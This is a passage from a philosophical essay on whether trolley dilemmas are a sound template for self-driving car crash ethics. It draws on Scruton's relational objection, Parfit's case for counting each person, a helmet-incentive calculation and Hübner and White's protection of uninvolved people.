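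That default is a policy with arguments for and against it. Lawlor grants that the bystander should divert the trolley, but still defends a very similar policy for self-driving cars, that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle unless it can do so without imposing risks on others.

JafariNaimi's concerns also apply to the default of braking in lane. The people most likely to be in the lane are those who have to cross where there is no crossing, and braking in lane leaves them with a risk that the street layout created. A city that adopts this policy without examining its crossings accepts the distribution of risk she objects to. Leaving out the selection rule does avoid one of the wrongs she fears, because the car does not need to classify anyone in order to brake.

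Whether cars "must not be programmed to kill" depends on what that phrase prohibits.

Read narrowly, the objection is to software that picks out people to put at risk. This fits Parvin's remark that moral algorithms shouldn't handle life-and-death situations, and a manufacturer could comply. The reading is defensible, but its supporters should admit that a car that never chooses whom to put at risk will sometimes hit five people when it could have swerved and hit one. Anyone who finds that acceptable needs a reason, perhaps that the five were already in danger and the one was not, and philosophers have used trolley dilemmas to examine reasons of this kind.

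One could also read the phrase as prohibiting any software whose design affects who dies. No moving car could meet that standard, because its speed, following distance and braking all affect who gets hurt, even if the engineers never thought about ethics.

The phrase might instead mean that we should not build our transport around cars that will face such situations. JafariNaimi's call to rethink mobility supports this reading, and it can still be held as a political position, though a driverless bus also needs a default for when it can't stop. Her three claims about ethical situations don't establish the position. That would require comparing the harm done by self-driving cars with the harm done by buses and trams, and with the harm done by human drivers, whom the cars might replace much sooner than any city could be rebuilt.

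The narrow reading is enough reason to reject using the Moral Machine's results as a selection rule. It doesn't imply that self-driving cars are wrong or that thinking about crashes in advance is pointless.

### Nyholm's reply

Nyholm accepts much of this criticism. He thinks drawing a very close analogy between trolleys and cars may be morally suspect, and he rejects considering only trolley-like cases. But he also rejects avoiding them altogether, because he argues that the comparison is bound to be useful. We can learn directly from trolley cases if they raise issues that matter for crashes, and if they don't, working out why not is a good way to clarify what does matter.

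Schäffner (2020) provides an example of the method. She compares dilemmas for crash software with ordinary accidents involving human drivers and with trolley cases, looking at who decides, how the decision is set up and what results from it.

Nyholm's reply sets too low a standard, because it counts a comparison as useful if either the similarities or the differences teach us something. Comparing self-driving cars with horses would also meet that standard, but nobody would call horses the right model for a crash algorithm. Nyholm has defended the comparison but given up the claim that the trolley problem is a template. JafariNaimi could agree with him that listing the differences helps, since she mostly does the same in her three claims.

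She might still object to Nyholm's choice of differences, which concern risk, legal and moral responsibility, and whether some of the people involved created the danger. These are important, but they all distinguish one crash from another. Someone who starts with a trolley case and corrects it point by point may never consider a bus lane. Parvin calls it "a failure of ethical imagination" to treat the ethics of these cars as a matter of life and death at the intersection. Nyholm would presumably answer with his proposed division of labour, in which some researchers study the comparison while others study different things. That works if funding and public attention are divided the same way, but the headlines from 2015 onward suggest that, in the press at least, they weren't.

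JafariNaimi's objection is better understood as saying that trolley dilemmas leave out the wrong things for someone deciding about transport, not that abstraction itself is a fault. A city's casualty figures are abstract too, and a planner acting on her concern would need them. In *Off the Rails*, Heywood and Reed (2023) describe how anthropologists, who tend to prefer rich context, have criticised ethical thought experiments as "thin". They also suggest how philosophers might defend such experiments, and urge their colleagues to pay attention to stylised reasoning even though it conflicts with the discipline's preferences.

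### Machine ethics after *Auto-Correct*

Maya Indira Ganesh takes this criticism further in *Auto-Correct* (2025), a cultural study of the driverless car and its failures. In an interview with Muravyov, *Irony is an opportunity for ambivalence*, she argues that ethics "can't just live inside machines" and that we need to ask how we want to organise our cities and societies. She accepts that building values into software can work at small scales, as when a platform removes clearly illegal material, but she doesn't think it works for something as complex as driverless cars in a city.

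Her book concentrates on how the cars actually fail. She accepts Muravyov's summary of the crashes she discusses, which identifies three patterns. A person loses concentration and can't take over when the car needs it, the vision system doesn't register an object properly, or the surroundings lack something the car depends on, and none of these is a choice between victims.

According to Muravyov's summary, companies are responding to surroundings that don't suit self-driving cars by reshaping cities to fit them. This complicates JafariNaimi's hopes, because critics of the technology are not the only ones who want to rethink the street, and a redesign could make pedestrians worse off. Ganesh sees a precedent in American jaywalking laws, which made pedestrians responsible for keeping out of the way of early motorists. She thinks developers are repeating the pattern today when they excuse the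 machine as a learner and blame the person it hit.

Ganesh is more radical than JafariNaimi about what to do next. She suggests that "ethics" may now be the wrong word, because companies have used it for self-regulation that they drop when it becomes inconvenient. She would rather have an open argument about the values and power behind the technology. Muravyov objects that individual decisions still matter ethically even when organisations constrain them, and Ganesh agrees that nothing can substitute for personal reckoning. Whatever we call the subject, an engineer setting the braking default would be an example.

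Other recent writers think we can't put off the downstream question. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair on how to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Like it or not, they write, "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill." Ganesh also wants society rather than the industry to decide, so she could accept that part of the claim. But the claim also assumes that the decision must be about victims. A legislature could instead decide who bears the risk, without choosing anyone to kill, by requiring cars to brake in their lanes and lowering the speed limit wherever people have to cross.

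## Scruton's objection that the dilemma removes moral relationships

The English philosopher Roger Scruton (1944–2020) objected that trolley dilemmas leave out what people owe one another, before JafariNaimi criticized them for leaving out the street and its history. In *Parfit the Perfectionist* (2014), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, he set out to describe "the destructive effect of 'trolley problems' on ethical reasoning". He returned to the subject in *On Human Nature* (2017), a short book developed from lectures he gave at Princeton in 2013.

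His main targets were Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher whose *On What Matters* had come out in 2011, and Peter Singer, probably the best-known living utilitarian. Cars and machines don't appear in the article's abstract or in the book's discussion of trolley cases. Using his objection against the template claim is therefore an inference, which needs to be tested separately.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

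On Scruton's reading, Parfit and Singer think a good person tries to bring about the best outcome in every moral dilemma. They discuss such dilemmas through examples like the runaway trolley, or a lifeboat that can reach only one of two groups of drowning people. Scruton complains that these examples contain almost none of the relationships that would matter morally, leaving only a sum. He also considers the procedure circular, because if philosophers remove everything except the numbers, people can only decide the case by the numbers, and the case is then no evidence that morality is about numbers.

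Scruton illustrates this with Parfit's treatment of parental love. Parfit argues that the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them would not require you to save several strangers rather than your own child. More people would survive if everyone followed such a requirement, but parents would have to love their children much less, and Parfit thinks that would be worse overall. Scruton agrees with Parfit's conclusion but not with his reason for it. He thinks a child has a claim on its parents that strangers don't have, and that this is enough to justify saving the child, without any prediction about the effects of parental love.

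Scruton accepts that moral judgement compares options, and he counts it in favour of consequentialism that it explains such comparisons easily, whereas theories like Kant's have trouble with them. But he thinks many comparisons are not calculations. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina asks herself whether it would be better to leave her husband for Vronsky. Scruton imagines her reasoning that leaving would make two healthy young people happy and one old man unhappy, that staying would do the reverse, and that leaving is therefore two and a half times better. This calculation leaves out her son, and nobody would think she was taking the question seriously.

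### Answering to one another

Scruton's criticism rests on his view that morality comes from the practice of holding one another to account. I can ask you why you did something, and you can give your reasons, offer an excuse, or admit that you were wrong and try to make amends. Religion & Liberty Online's *Book Review* quotes his remark that morality exists partly because it enables us "to live on negotiated terms with others".

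Scruton takes part of this objection from the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, whose lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) describes "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude, guilt and forgiveness. These attitudes respond to the good or ill will that people show in their actions. If a man treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped or acted out of contempt, but you will resent him only if he acted out of contempt. We sometimes suspend these attitudes, for example towards someone suffering from a delusion, and think instead about how to manage or treat him. Strawson thought we could not live with one another if we took that detached view of everybody all the time. In *Parfit the Perfectionist*, Scruton argues that moral reasoning develops from reactive attitudes as people try to agree on what to praise and blame.

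In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall adds an account of the reasons involved. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could point out to him that pain is bad and that he is well placed to end yours. That reason would apply to anybody who could help, and a passer-by could give it as well as you could. Or you could demand that he get off your foot, claiming the authority to make that demand and treating him as answerable to you if he ignores it. Darwall calls a reason second-personal if it depends on such a demand, and he thinks that duties, rights and blame all involve second-personal reasons.

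Someone who decides a trolley dilemma by counting deaths uses only a reason that any passer-by could have given, which is that deaths are bad and the person at the switch can prevent some of them. Nobody on the tracks has dealt with her before or can ask her to explain herself afterwards.

Scruton's concern with accountability also explains his remark that Lenin and Mao were experts in trolley problems. He means that they were always ready to switch history from one set of victims to another for the sake of a better future. When that future turned out badly, their apologists regretted the "mistakes". Scruton thinks consequentialism invites this excuse because it treats wrongdoing as an error of calculation. This criticism is unfair to Parfit. A trolley dilemma stipulates that the five will certainly live if the agent diverts the trolley, and no revolutionary has ever had such certainty. Someone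 who accepts the exchange when the outcome is certain can consistently refuse it when the benefit is a guess about the next fifty years.

### Three people on the side track

In Thomson's bystander case, five strangers are on the main track. Changing only who is on the side track shows what difference a relationship makes.

In the first version, the one person is also a stranger. The agent has made no commitment to anyone and has the same general duties to all six. Most people think it is permissible for her to turn the trolley, and Scruton's view doesn't rule it out.

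Next, suppose the person on the side track is the agent's daughter. There are still five lives against one, but few people would blame the agent for leaving the switch alone, and many would be horrified if she threw it without hesitating. This is because she has a parent's duty to the girl, not because the girl's life is worth more than the others. A passer-by has no such duty. If he threw the switch, the mother would be devastated, but it's much less clear that he would have wronged her or her daughter. Sharp's questionnaire already included this relationship, but later philosophers left it out.

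In the third version, the person on the side track is a workman who went there only because the agent promised to keep trolleys off it. If she diverts the trolley, he has a complaint that the stranger in the first version did not have, because she has used his trust to put him in danger. Unlike the daughter's claim, his comes from the agent's promise, and he could have released the agent from it beforehand.

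A rule that counts only deaths gives the same answer in all three versions. So does Keeling's formula for choosing under uncertainty, if u, the moral value of an outcome, does not depend on who is acting. The formula would reflect the mother's duty only if the daughter's death counted for more when the mother is at the switch than when the passer-by is. One could write this agent-dependent value as uₐ(x), where a is the agent, but a utilitarian, who counts everyone equally, cannot accept it. Scruton would presumably add that the subscript records the mother's duty but does not explain why she has it.

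The first version also bears on a point sometimes attributed to Scruton, that diverting the trolley doesn't make anyone a consequentialist. His chapter on the moral life contains the premises for it. He says that we should try to get good results from our choices, and that a trivial duty shouldn't stop us from doing some obvious good, but that consequences come second to the obligations at the core of moral life. When all six people are strangers, the agent has no special obligation to any of them and can decide by the number of lives saved. Someone with this view and a utilitarian would both throw the switch. They would disagree only when the daughter or the workman was on the side track, so we can't tell them apart by their answers to the standard dilemma.

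Scruton's view is less helpful when more lives are at stake. If five hundred people were on the main track, most of us would probably expect the agent to break her promise to the workman, and some would expect her to sacrifice even her daughter. Scruton allows duties to give way but provides no method for deciding when, and a utilitarian would say that this decision requires some calculation.

### What a case about strangers can isolate

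Philosophers who use trolley dilemmas as idealisations can reply that they make everyone a stranger on purpose, so that relationships don't obscure the factor they are studying. If the agent's daughter were on one of the tracks, it would be harder to tell whether numbers matter, or whether killing is worse than letting die.

The charge of circularity is also hard to sustain against the trolley problem as a whole. Everyone in the footbridge case is a stranger too, yet most people judge it differently from the bystander's switch, so their judgments must depend on more than the number of lives, even without personal ties. Scruton mentions in a footnote that R. M. Hare, a utilitarian and Parfit's teacher, disliked trolley problems for the opposite reason. Hare thought opponents of consequentialism resorted to them in a last attempt to hold off utilitarianism, and the same examples can hardly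 be rigged in favour of both sides.

In *Types of Intuition*, published in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel connects trolley cases to a real episode in which the philosopher Stuart Hampshire could not bring himself to falsely promise life to a man facing certain death, despite powerful practical reasons to do so. Nagel thinks that even people who believe Hampshire should have lied can feel the force of what stopped him. He says trolley cases are more artificial but help to trace boundaries around people that are a real part of morality. Nagel's argument answers Scruton's suspicion that the cases have lost contact with ordinary moral thought. The episode also partly supports Scruton, since Hampshire's difficulty involved another person who would have been relying on his word.

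Scruton is least persuasive when he dismisses an example only because it is strange. He quotes Parfit's choice between two options. Under A, Tom lives for 70 years, Dick lives for 50, and Harry never exists. Under B, Tom lives for 50 years, Dick never exists, and Harry lives for 70. Scruton is right that this is nothing like a real moral dilemma, but Parfit uses cases like this to test T. M. Scanlon's view that moral reasons must always belong to particular people. Each option contains 120 years of life, so adding up the years can't decide between them. Tom is the only person who exists either way, and he would lose twenty years under B, so on Scanlon's view his loss seems to settle the matter in favour of A. Scruton largely sides with Scanlon, so he needs an answer to the example even if nobody will ever face it.

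The defence from isolation has a limit, however. Excluding relationships from a thought experiment doesn't show that they are irrelevant outside it. Someone who has learned from cases about strangers on tracks that numbers matter still has to consider relationships before deciding what a particular person should do. Researchers who treat answers to such cases as a selection rule omit this step.

### Why each person should count

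Parfit also gave a reason for counting people that does not treat them as mere quantities, in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), a reply to the American philosopher John Taurek. Taurek had argued that we have no general duty to save five strangers rather than one, because nobody suffers five deaths. He would have tossed a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Parfit replied that we save the larger group because we give equal weight to saving each person, so saving more people counts for more.

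Suppose there is one stranger on each track, and the agent tosses a coin to decide whom to save. A second stranger then joins one of them. If she still tosses the coin, the newcomer's presence has made no difference to her decision, and he could fairly ask her why his life didn't matter. Darwall and Scruton put such demands from one person to another at the centre of morality, so their view supports counting lives when everyone has an equal claim on the agent, but not relying on numbers alone when one of the people is her daughter.

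Scruton may also overstate the difference between his own view and its rivals. Many philosophers think Kant's idea of respect for persons explains why Thomson's surgeon may not operate. Allan Gibbard acknowledges this in his London Review of Books review of Parfit's *On What Matters*, but observes that on first inspection it isn't clear that Kant's formulas rule out utilitarianism. If they don't, a morality founded on relations between persons might still require us to maximise welfare, and Scruton would need a further argument to show that it doesn't.

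Obligation can also crowd out personal feeling. In an example from Railton (1984), Lisa thanks her friend Helen for her help, and Helen replies that it was the least she could do after all Lisa had done for her, and that they had agreed long ago to stick together. Railton finds this reply troubling, although Helen appeals to debts and promises and calculates nothing. A mother who rescued her daughter only because she owed it to her might trouble us too. Railton argues that a consequentialist can live by attachments that don't involve calculation, as long as this is better overall. Parfit defends parental love in a similar way, and Scruton's objection to Parfit would also apply to Railton's solution.

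### Rules for people who don't know each other

The case of the daughter on the side track is a problem for anyone applying Scruton's objection to public policy. We expect a mother to favour her daughter unless she is acting as a judge. Glover says in *Ethics and Humanity* that we are appalled if a principle of impartiality leads a parent with a few places in a lifeboat to make his own children wait their turn. But we would be at least as appalled by a shipping company that reserved places for its directors' children. People who write rules for strangers, including those who write software for every car of a given model, arguably ought to ignore their personal ties.

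Scruton's view allows for impartiality. He endorses Adam Smith's idea that the true judge of our conduct is an impartial spectator, who observes it without having a stake in it. Price (2017), in *Only Human*, quotes his conclusion that "the impartial other sets the standard that we all must meet", which bothers Price because it sounds to him like a conservative prescribing his own standards. The conclusion can also mean that people should be able to defend their conduct to someone who isn't on their side, which is less objectionable. The first of six principles that Religion & Liberty Online lists from Scruton's book is that whatever justifies or condemns one person must do the same for another in identical circumstances, and a rule-maker who spared her own relatives would violate it.

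An impartial official still has relationships with the people her decisions affect. Like a judge, she owes them impartiality because of her office, and they can complain if she fails. So Scruton can accept that a rule for cars should ignore whose child is in the road, and still insist that the rule depends on what makers, passengers and pedestrians owe one another.

### Passengers, pedestrians and carmakers

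The car's designers have never met the people in a crash dilemma, and the people on the pavement usually don't know the people in the car. If Scruton's objection were only about families and friends, it would barely weaken the template claim, because the relationships the dilemma removes are mostly absent from the road anyway.

The main exception is the family inside the car. Bonnefon and colleagues found a gap in their surveys between the cars people approved of and the ones they would buy, and attributed it to a temptation to free-ride. Scruton's view suggests a kinder interpretation. A father choosing a car has a duty to protect his daughter that doesn't apply when he says what all cars should do, so he can give different answers without hypocrisy. The surveys can't show which interpretation is right, because the buyer was in the imagined car too, and his answer may reflect fear for his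 own life. A father's duty to his daughter also doesn't give her a stronger claim on the other people in the street.

Strangers can also have duties to each other. Scruton makes this point with the parable of the Good Samaritan, who finds an injured man on the road, takes him to an inn, pays for his care, and comes back to see how he is. Scruton reads the Samaritan as recognising an obligation to this particular man, whom he had never met. He finds this more plausible than the reading many people give, that the parable is a call to do good to everyone impartially.

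A driver owes a pedestrian care even before an emergency, because he brings a heavy, fast machine close to someone who poses no comparable danger to him. When a self-driving car replaces the driver, the duty remains, though it may pass to others. This gives rule-makers a reason to distinguish passengers from pedestrians regardless of how many there are of each. The slight preference for sparing pedestrians in the Moral Machine experiment doesn't show who imposed the risk on whom. The comparison between passengers and pedestrians also changes if the pedestrian wrongly caused the emergency.

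The relationship between carmaker and passenger looks more like the agent's promise to the workman. A passenger pays for the car, gives up control of it, and relies on the company to keep her safe. If the company had told her that its cars would never sacrifice their passengers, she would have a serious complaint when one did. But a promise to one person can't cancel a duty to another. The agent kept her promise by leaving the switch alone, so she let the five die but didn't kill them. A car, however, might be able to protect its passenger only by swerving into someone on the pavement, who never agreed to the promise. The company had no right to promise that kind of protection, so at most its promise supports a refusal to sacrifice the passenger. A carmaker's duties to its customers and the public also depend on law and industry practice.

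These relationships also matter after a crash. Scruton mentions a driver who runs over a child, tells the parents he is terribly sorry, and drives on. In his view, the driver has not earned their forgiveness, because he must first try to repair the harm and show that he understands how great it was. A trolley dilemma ends when somebody dies, so it can't include any of this. If a self-driving car hits the child, the parents will want to know why. It would make little sense for them to resent the software, which Strawson would regard as something to repair or withdraw. Somebody at the company that built or ran the car would have to explain the decision to them. If that person only compared the number of people on each path, the parents would not learn what the company had owed their child.

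## Whether trolley dilemmas favour a thin utilitarianism

Scruton complained that trolley dilemmas leave us nothing to consider but arithmetic, and JafariNaimi objects to their "utilitarian" framing. The charge is that if a case shows only who dies, anyone who answers it will look like some kind of utilitarian, whatever they believe.

Trolley dilemmas favour thin utilitarianism, a crude version of the theory on which the best option is the one with the fewest immediate deaths. A full utilitarian wants to maximise total welfare, so she also asks how likely each outcome is, how badly the survivors would be hurt, and how people would behave once they knew that cars followed the rule. Her answers can reverse the verdict. Showing that counting deaths is a bad way to program cars is therefore not enough to show that utilitarianism is false.

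### What one dilemma gives people to reason with

Pamela Robinson, a philosopher working on ethical algorithms for self-driving cars, accepts this criticism as it applies to surveys about the cars. In the Pacific Standard interview *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?*, she says that Foot's readers could compare the tram case with the judge case, and that the difference between them suggested a problem for consequentialism. But the surveys presented only cases in which utilitarianism makes sense, which she thinks probably creates a presumption in its favour.

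Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, notice a similar pattern in the pictures that researchers show to respondents. Nearly everyone pictured is already on the road or stepping onto it, and no one is sitting in a café that the car could drive into to save the people ahead. Respondents never see the kind of case where minimising deaths looks worst, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would accept it there.

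The charge that trolley dilemmas favour a thin utilitarianism needs one correction, because Moral Machine respondents were also shown whether people were young or old, executives or homeless, and they used this information. Favouring executives isn't obviously utilitarian, since a utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally. A dilemma that shows only who dies therefore lets people either count the victims or rank them, and ranking them is arguably worse.

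Adding probabilities makes the reasoning less crude, but not by much. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives what he calls a primitive form of the function a car might minimise:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x|X),

where X is a path the car could take, x is a possible outcome of taking it, s(x) is the severity of that outcome, and P(x|X) is its probability. The formula can treat a broken leg as less bad than a death, and a likely death as worse than an unlikely one. Goodall considers severity the hardest part morally, because it puts death, injury and property damage on a single scale. But all the outcomes he lists occur in the crash itself. The formula has no term for what other people do later because cars use it.

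In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) imagines your car on a narrow cliff road when a school bus carrying 28 children comes round the corner, partly in your lane. If the car brakes and hits the bus, each of the 30 people involved has, say, a one in three chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is ten. If it drives off the cliff, only you die. Someone who cares only about minimising deaths should have the car drive off the cliff.

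Other drivers may learn how a utilitarian car makes decisions and exploit it. Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022), in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, describe the "Chicken Problem", which they credit to Lin. Two human drivers on a bridge deliberately occupy every lane because they know that a utilitarian car will swerve off the bridge to avoid them. A rule that saves a busload of children in one emergency could therefore let bullies kill passengers in another, and studying only the bus case would not reveal this risk.

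### Two motorcyclists

The helmet case shows the difference between thin and full utilitarianism most clearly. A self-driving car is about to crash and must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Goodall used the case in 2014 to object to minimising harm. A car that minimised harm would hit the helmeted rider, who is more likely to survive, and so would target people who paid for their safety. Lin, who cites earlier discussions of the case, adds that some riders might stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets.

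Suppose, using invented numbers, that the helmeted rider would die with probability 0.3 if hit, and the other rider with probability 0.6. Counting the people hit gives a tie, but counting expected deaths favours hitting the helmeted rider. If cars face ten such choices a year, always hitting the helmeted rider saves an expected 10 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 3 lives a year compared with always hitting the other.

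Now suppose that some riders respond by giving up their helmets, and that these riders have 20 ordinary crashes a year. Without a helmet, the probability of dying in each crash is 0.3 higher, so 20 × 0.3 = 6 more people die each year. That is twice the three lives the rule saves in the crashes its designers considered.

The table adds a third policy, under which the car ignores helmets and hits each rider half the time. The table assumes that the ten choices still arise each year and that only the policy of hitting the helmeted rider changes how riders behave.

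| Policy | Deaths in the ten choices | Extra deaths in ordinary crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the helmeted rider | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Ignore helmets | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Hit the rider without a helmet | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The result doesn't depend on how much a helmet helps. Zócalo Public Square cites a US road-safety agency's figure that helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42 percent, which is less than the 50 percent assumed here. If a helmet lowers the risk of death by the same amount, d, in both kinds of crash, then n choices save nd lives and m ordinary crashes without helmets add md deaths. The rule therefore causes more deaths than always hitting the unhelmeted rider whenever m is greater than n. Since ordinary crashes are far more common than crash dilemmas, a small fall in helmet use could be enough.

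On these numbers, riders would be making a mistake if they gave up their helmets. They would avoid being hit in at most ten crashes, which would have killed about three of them, and make twenty others deadlier, which would kill six. Reason's *Applied Philosophy* also notes that a rider without a helmet is likelier to be hurt in some more common accident. A well-informed rider who wanted to live would keep the helmet on, and the rule would still save three lives. The argument from incentives therefore depends on riders who overestimate a rare danger, or who already disliked helmets and only needed an excuse. Some surely exist, but nobody knows whether there are enough. Keeping the rule secret wouldn't reliably prevent the reaction because, as Reason observes, such things tend to get out, especially when an injured person sues.

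Arfini and colleagues argue more generally that hitting the helmeted rider may seem acceptable in one accident but become a problem when every car always does it. Robinson agrees, and mentions other rules that could change behaviour, such as a rule that cars never hit people who cross in front of them. A full utilitarian can consider all of this, and may well decide that cars should ignore helmets.

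But she may also reach the less comfortable conclusion that cars should always hit the rider without a helmet, because this might lead more riders to wear one. On the invented numbers, that policy kills 1.5 more people a year than ignoring helmets, so it would save lives overall if it led riders to wear helmets in more than five ordinary crashes a year that they would otherwise have had without one. Someone who thinks it wrong to steer at one person to encourage others to wear helmets is objecting to utilitarianism itself, and including the long-run effects doesn't answer that objection.

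Fairness is a separate problem, which arises even when people can't change their behaviour in response. Goodall quotes figures from the traffic researcher Leonard Evans on collisions between two identical vehicles. If one driver is a man and the other a woman of similar age, the woman is 28% more likely to die. A 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Programming a car that could recognise faces to minimise deaths could therefore lead it to hit young men. They can't change their age, so the rule wouldn't create a perverse incentive like the one in the helmet case, but Goodall expects many people to find it disturbing.

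### Approving of the sacrifice without caring about everyone

Psychologists have often called people "utilitarian" if they approve of killing one person to save several. The virtual driving study has the label in its title, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*. In *'Utilitarian' Judgments in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Do Not Reflect Impartial Concern for the Greater Good*, Guy Kahane and colleagues (2015) tested whether the label is accurate.

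Researchers ran four studies comparing people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with their other attitudes. In the first, participants who more often approved of the sacrifice tended to be more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business and to score higher on psychopathic traits, within the range found in the general population. In the second, such participants agreed more with rational egoism (the view that it is rational to pursue one's own interests), gave less to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. A committed utilitarian should show the opposite pattern on all three measures. The last two studies found no association between approving of the sacrifice and typically utilitarian judgements about helping distant strangers or making sacrifices oneself, even when the researchers spelled out the utilitarian reasons for those judgements.

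In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), Kahane and colleagues proposed measuring support for instrumental harm separately from support for impartial beneficence. Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale asks people how much they agree with nine statements. Four concern instrumental harm, which means harming some people to help more people. The other five concern impartial beneficence, which means caring about everyone's welfare regardless of who they are, even at great cost to oneself. Among ordinary people, the two attitudes were independent. Empathic concern and identification with all humanity were associated with more impartial beneficence and less acceptance of instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, however, the two attitudes were closely associated, as one would expect of people who hold utilitarianism as a theory.

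These correlations undermine the inference from "most people chose the option with fewer deaths" to "most people are utilitarians". In Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, the gap between the cars people approved of and those they would buy fits the same pattern, because impartial beneficence would require people to accept the risk themselves. The correlations don't show that anyone who would turn the trolley is callous. They also don't transfer directly to cars, because a car that swerves into one pedestrian to avoid five isn't using him as a means.

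A single dilemma may also favour thin utilitarianism by making people seem to have a moral outlook that they lack. An engineer who relied on answers to such a dilemma in programming a car to minimise deaths could not say that the public had endorsed equal concern for everyone.

### What Foot, Thomson and Kamm were testing

JafariNaimi claims that trolley cases frame ethics in utilitarian terms. Nyholm notes that this is hard to reconcile with their history, since Foot, Thomson and Kamm used them to defend limits on maximising the good. In the footbridge and surgeon cases, most people reject the option that saves the most lives.

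Trolley cases can count against a thin utilitarianism even when the numbers are equal. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* describes a trolley taking a passenger to hospital when one innocent person is trapped on the track. The passenger will die of her injuries if the driver stops, but he will run over the person on the track if he doesn't. One person dies either way, so a thin utilitarian has no reason to prefer either option, yet it seems clear that the driver must stop. The usual explanation is that driving on would do harm, whereas stopping would only allow it.

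In one of Kamm's cases, a driver can stop his trolley from killing five people only by setting off a bomb, and a piece of the bomb will kill a bystander. Kamm thinks the driver may not set off the bomb, although he may turn the trolley onto one person. In both cases the driver would otherwise kill five, one person dies instead, and that death is a side effect that does nothing to save the five. If only deaths matter, the two cases must be judged alike.

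A utilitarian can answer that our intuitions about these cases are unreliable. Perhaps we dislike pushing people and setting off bombs because such acts are usually disastrous, and the dislike persists even when the case stipulates that they aren't. Kamm tries to guard against part of this explanation with a version of the footbridge case in which a button topples the man, so nobody has to touch him. She still judges it wrong to topple him. How much weight such judgements deserve remains disputed, but both sides need the contrasting cases to argue about it.

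Kamm returned to the subject in *The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem* (2020), a chapter about self-driving cars, medical treatment and the distribution of harm. According to Nyholm, she argues that many crash dilemmas do not reflect the moral distinctions that trolley cases are used to test. The trolley literature is about what a bystander may do when everyone under threat is equally innocent and saving some of them would mean killing others, but many of the Moral Machine's dilemmas concern a different question. Kamm also observes that people in real crashes are often partly to blame for the danger, a factor that affects their liability to harm and that the classic cases deliberately leave out.

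Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, praises the chapter for separating the cases' original philosophical role from the questions of legal liability, risk and responsible design that companies and engineers face. On this view, people abuse a trolley case when they take it out of the comparison that gave it a purpose and treat it as a small model of a crash. Lawlor, like Kamm, compares trolley cases with experiments. He denies that they work like social scientists' models, which are supposed to resemble their subjects.

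In her later book *Rights and Their Limits*, Kamm considers whether the trolley problem can help determine which rights are at stake in programming self-driving cars. She doesn't conclude that philosophers should study the two separately.

### Involved and uninvolved people

Hübner and White try to use the trolley literature in this way. They argue against Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who hold that purely self-interested people would choose a rule of minimising harm. If everyone could set their own car, each person would do better with a car that always put its occupants first, whatever others chose. But if everyone chose that setting, everyone would be worse off than if all cars minimised harm. Gogoll and Müller's solution to this prisoner's dilemma is a compulsory setting.

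One argument for a utilitarian rule starts with a person who doesn't know where she will be in a future accident and gives every position the same probability. If five people are in the road and one is on the pavement, she should want the car to swerve onto the pavement, since that lowers her risk of being hit from 5/6 to 1/6. The argument leads to a utilitarian rule without requiring anyone to believe in utilitarianism.

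Hübner and White reply that the same reasoning would support the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery" of 1975. In Harris's imagined society, whenever one healthy person's organs could save two or more patients, a computer picks someone at random and doctors kill that person for the organs. Everyone is more likely to receive an organ than to be killed for one, so a self-interested person should vote for the scheme, yet most of us think the doctors would be committing murder.

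They want to keep minimising harm but limit it with a constraint that protects "uninvolved" people, and they find two ways to define the term. The first, based on Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties, counts someone as uninvolved if the car would not hit her unless it took some action, such as swerving. The second comes from a 1976 article in which Thomson discusses what people can claim from one another. In one of her examples, five workmen on the main track know the danger and receive higher wages for it, while a picnicker is on the side track because the mayor invited him and guaranteed his safety. Thomson thinks that if the mayor is at the switch, he must let the five die. Under this second definition, someone is uninvolved if she can legitimately expect to be safe where she is and has not accepted the risks of traffic.

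The two definitions often disagree:

| Person | Uninvolved because the car would otherwise miss her? | Uninvolved because she has not entered traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer in a roadside café | Yes | Yes |
| Motorcyclist in the next lane | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian on the pavement, in the path of a skidding car | No | Yes |
| Passenger in the car | No | No |

Hübner and White leave the choice between them open. The first would forbid a car to swerve into any occupied lane, pavement or building. That rule is simple and makes the car easy to predict, but it is stricter than the usual judgement about Thomson's bystander. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman on the side track, who would otherwise be safe. Anyone who adopts the rule must therefore explain why cars are different, unless they accept Thomson's later view that the bystander must not turn the trolley.

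The second definition avoids this difficulty because the six people on the tracks have equal claims. However, it is harder to apply to people who had little choice about entering traffic. A woman who crosses a busy road because she has no other way to reach the shops has entered traffic, but it would be odd to say she has agreed to its risks.

A full utilitarian could also protect the customer in the café, since people would be afraid to sit near a road if cars might swerve into them for the greater good. But if the public never found out, or got used to the risk, the utilitarian would have no reason left to refuse to sacrifice the customer, while Hübner and White's constraint would still apply.

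Hübner and White's constraint gives the motorcyclists less protection. In Arfini and colleagues' version, a beam falls in front of the car. The car can go left and kill a rider without a helmet, go right and probably kill a rider with one, or hit the beam and kill its passenger. On the first definition, both riders are uninvolved, so the car must hit the beam. On the second, all three people have entered traffic, so the rule requires minimising harm and the car hits the helmeted rider. Hübner and White allow carelessness to weaken a person's claim, which might help the helmeted rider, but they don't say how much.

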